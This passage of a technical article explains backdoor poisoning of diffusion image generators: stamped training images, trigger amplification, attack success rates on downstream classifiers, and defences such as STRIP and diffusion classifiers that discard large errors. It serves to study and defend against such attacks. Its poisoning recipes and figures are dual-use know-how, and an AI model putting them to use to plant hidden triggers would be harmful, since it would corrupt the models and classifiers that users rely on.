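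A backdoor can also succeed in the generator but have little or no effect on a classifier trained on its images. According to an online summary of *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, classifiers trained on images from generators with older backdoors had an ASR of 0% for Rickrolling and BadT2I's object version, and 12.9% for BadT2I's patch version. An object backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat may confuse a classifier, but it leaves no mark that the attacker could later add to a photograph.

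An evaluator therefore needs all three measurements to understand this kind of attack. FID helps predict whether a user will accept the generator, and the classifier's ASR measures the harm. If the ASR is low, a payload detector can help show whether the generator failed to draw the pattern or the classifier failed to learn it. A classifier's ASR would be irrelevant for an attack meant to show people an offensive picture, because the harm is complete once the picture appears.

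### Stamped pictures and trigger amplification

In an earlier study, *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) used poisoned generators to protect classifiers. They tested whether BadNets, which stamps and mislabels training images, also works on diffusion models. Unlike Chou and colleagues, they changed only the training data, adding a small black-and-white square or a faint Hello Kitty to pictures of various things and captioning them "A photo of a garbage truck".

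They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after stamping 10% of the pictures from the other nine classes with the square. They then generated 1,000 pictures with the garbage-truck caption:

- 54.0% had the stamp and showed something else
- 19.4% had the stamp and showed a garbage truck
- 26.1% showed an ordinary garbage truck
- 0.5% showed something else without the stamp.

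The stamped garbage trucks are surprising because no real picture of a garbage truck in the training data had a stamp. The model apparently learned to associate the stamp with the caption, independently of the objects in the stamped pictures.

As an attack on users, this is not very stealthy, since anyone who asks for a garbage truck may see the result. BiBadDiff uses the same method and scored poorly in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. But FID would not reveal the attack if the evaluator used only other captions, on which the poisoned model scored 22.88 and a normal one 22.91.

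In total, 73.4% of the generated pictures had the stamp. Pan and colleagues call the increase over the training data "trigger amplification". The 10% poisoning rate is the wrong baseline for it, because all the stamped pictures have the same caption. If p is the share of other-class pictures that the attacker stamps, N_other the number of those pictures and N_target the number of real target pictures, then the stamped share under the target caption is

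p_t = p · N_other / (p · N_other + N_target)

With ten equal classes and p = 0.1, this is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The stamp was therefore about one and a half times as common in the outputs as in the relevant training data, rather than seven times. The table gives the same comparison for both datasets. It treats ImageNette's classes as equal in size, while Caltech15 has fifteen classes of 200 pictures each.

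| Dataset | Other-class pictures stamped | Stamped share under the target caption, training | Stamped share, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% |

Amplification can help a defender who suspects that a dataset contains poisoned images. The defender trains a generator on the dataset, produces new pictures and runs an existing detector on those. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors, including STRIP, and all of them distinguished stamped from clean pictures better in the generated set than in the original. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.001 to 0.252. The method requires a lot of computation, since training each generator took about 24 hours on four graphics processors. It also flags only generated pictures, so the defender still has to find the poisoned originals.

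Alternatively, the defender can train the classifier on the generated pictures. With the square on 1% of ImageNette's other-class pictures, a classifier trained on the original data had an ASR of 87.1%. Training on generated data instead reduced the ASR to 0.7% and clean accuracy from 99.4% to 96.9%. When so few pictures are stamped, most of the generated pictures with the stamp show garbage trucks, so their labels are correct. The protection was much weaker when 5% were stamped, with an ASR of 55.6%, and on Caltech15 with the Hello Kitty stamp, where the ASR was 47.7% even at 1%.

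Stamped pictures with correct labels can plant a backdoor in a classifier, and both *Data-Chain Backdoor* and the same-class attack by Aiken and colleagues rely on them. On CIFAR-10, correctly labelled pictures with a magenta square produced an ASR of 96.5%. Pan and colleagues' claim that such pictures don't disrupt classification therefore can't be true in general. Their results may differ because they started from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, which could recognise a garbage truck without relying on the stamp. A defender who generates a cleaner training set should still test the new classifier for backdoors.

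### A diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify pictures itself. The program adds noise ε to a picture at several steps t, asks the model to predict that noise under each possible class c, and chooses the class with the smallest average error:

label = the class c that minimises E‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖²

A model should denoise a picture of a ship more easily when it is given the label "ship". If the model was trained on stamped pictures with the target label, it should also denoise the stamp more easily under that label, which can lead it to classify a stamped picture as the target.

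Pan and colleagues compared such a classifier with an ordinary one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They also tried discarding the largest 10% of the errors before choosing a class. The stamped area has large errors under the other labels, so discarding those errors reduces the stamp's influence.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, diffusion classifier | ASR, largest errors discarded | Clean accuracy, largest errors discarded |
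|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 13.6% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 97.0% | 39.0% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 98.6% | 45.7% | 90.9% |

Discarding errors provided most of the robustness at the higher poisoning rates, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three to four points. Without that step, the diffusion classifier was nearly as vulnerable as ResNet-18.

When a generator acts as a classifier, scoring a backdoor only requires comparing labels, as with any classifier. Neural Cleanse would again have a complete list of targets to search, but the search would be slow because classifying one image takes repeated noise predictions for every class.
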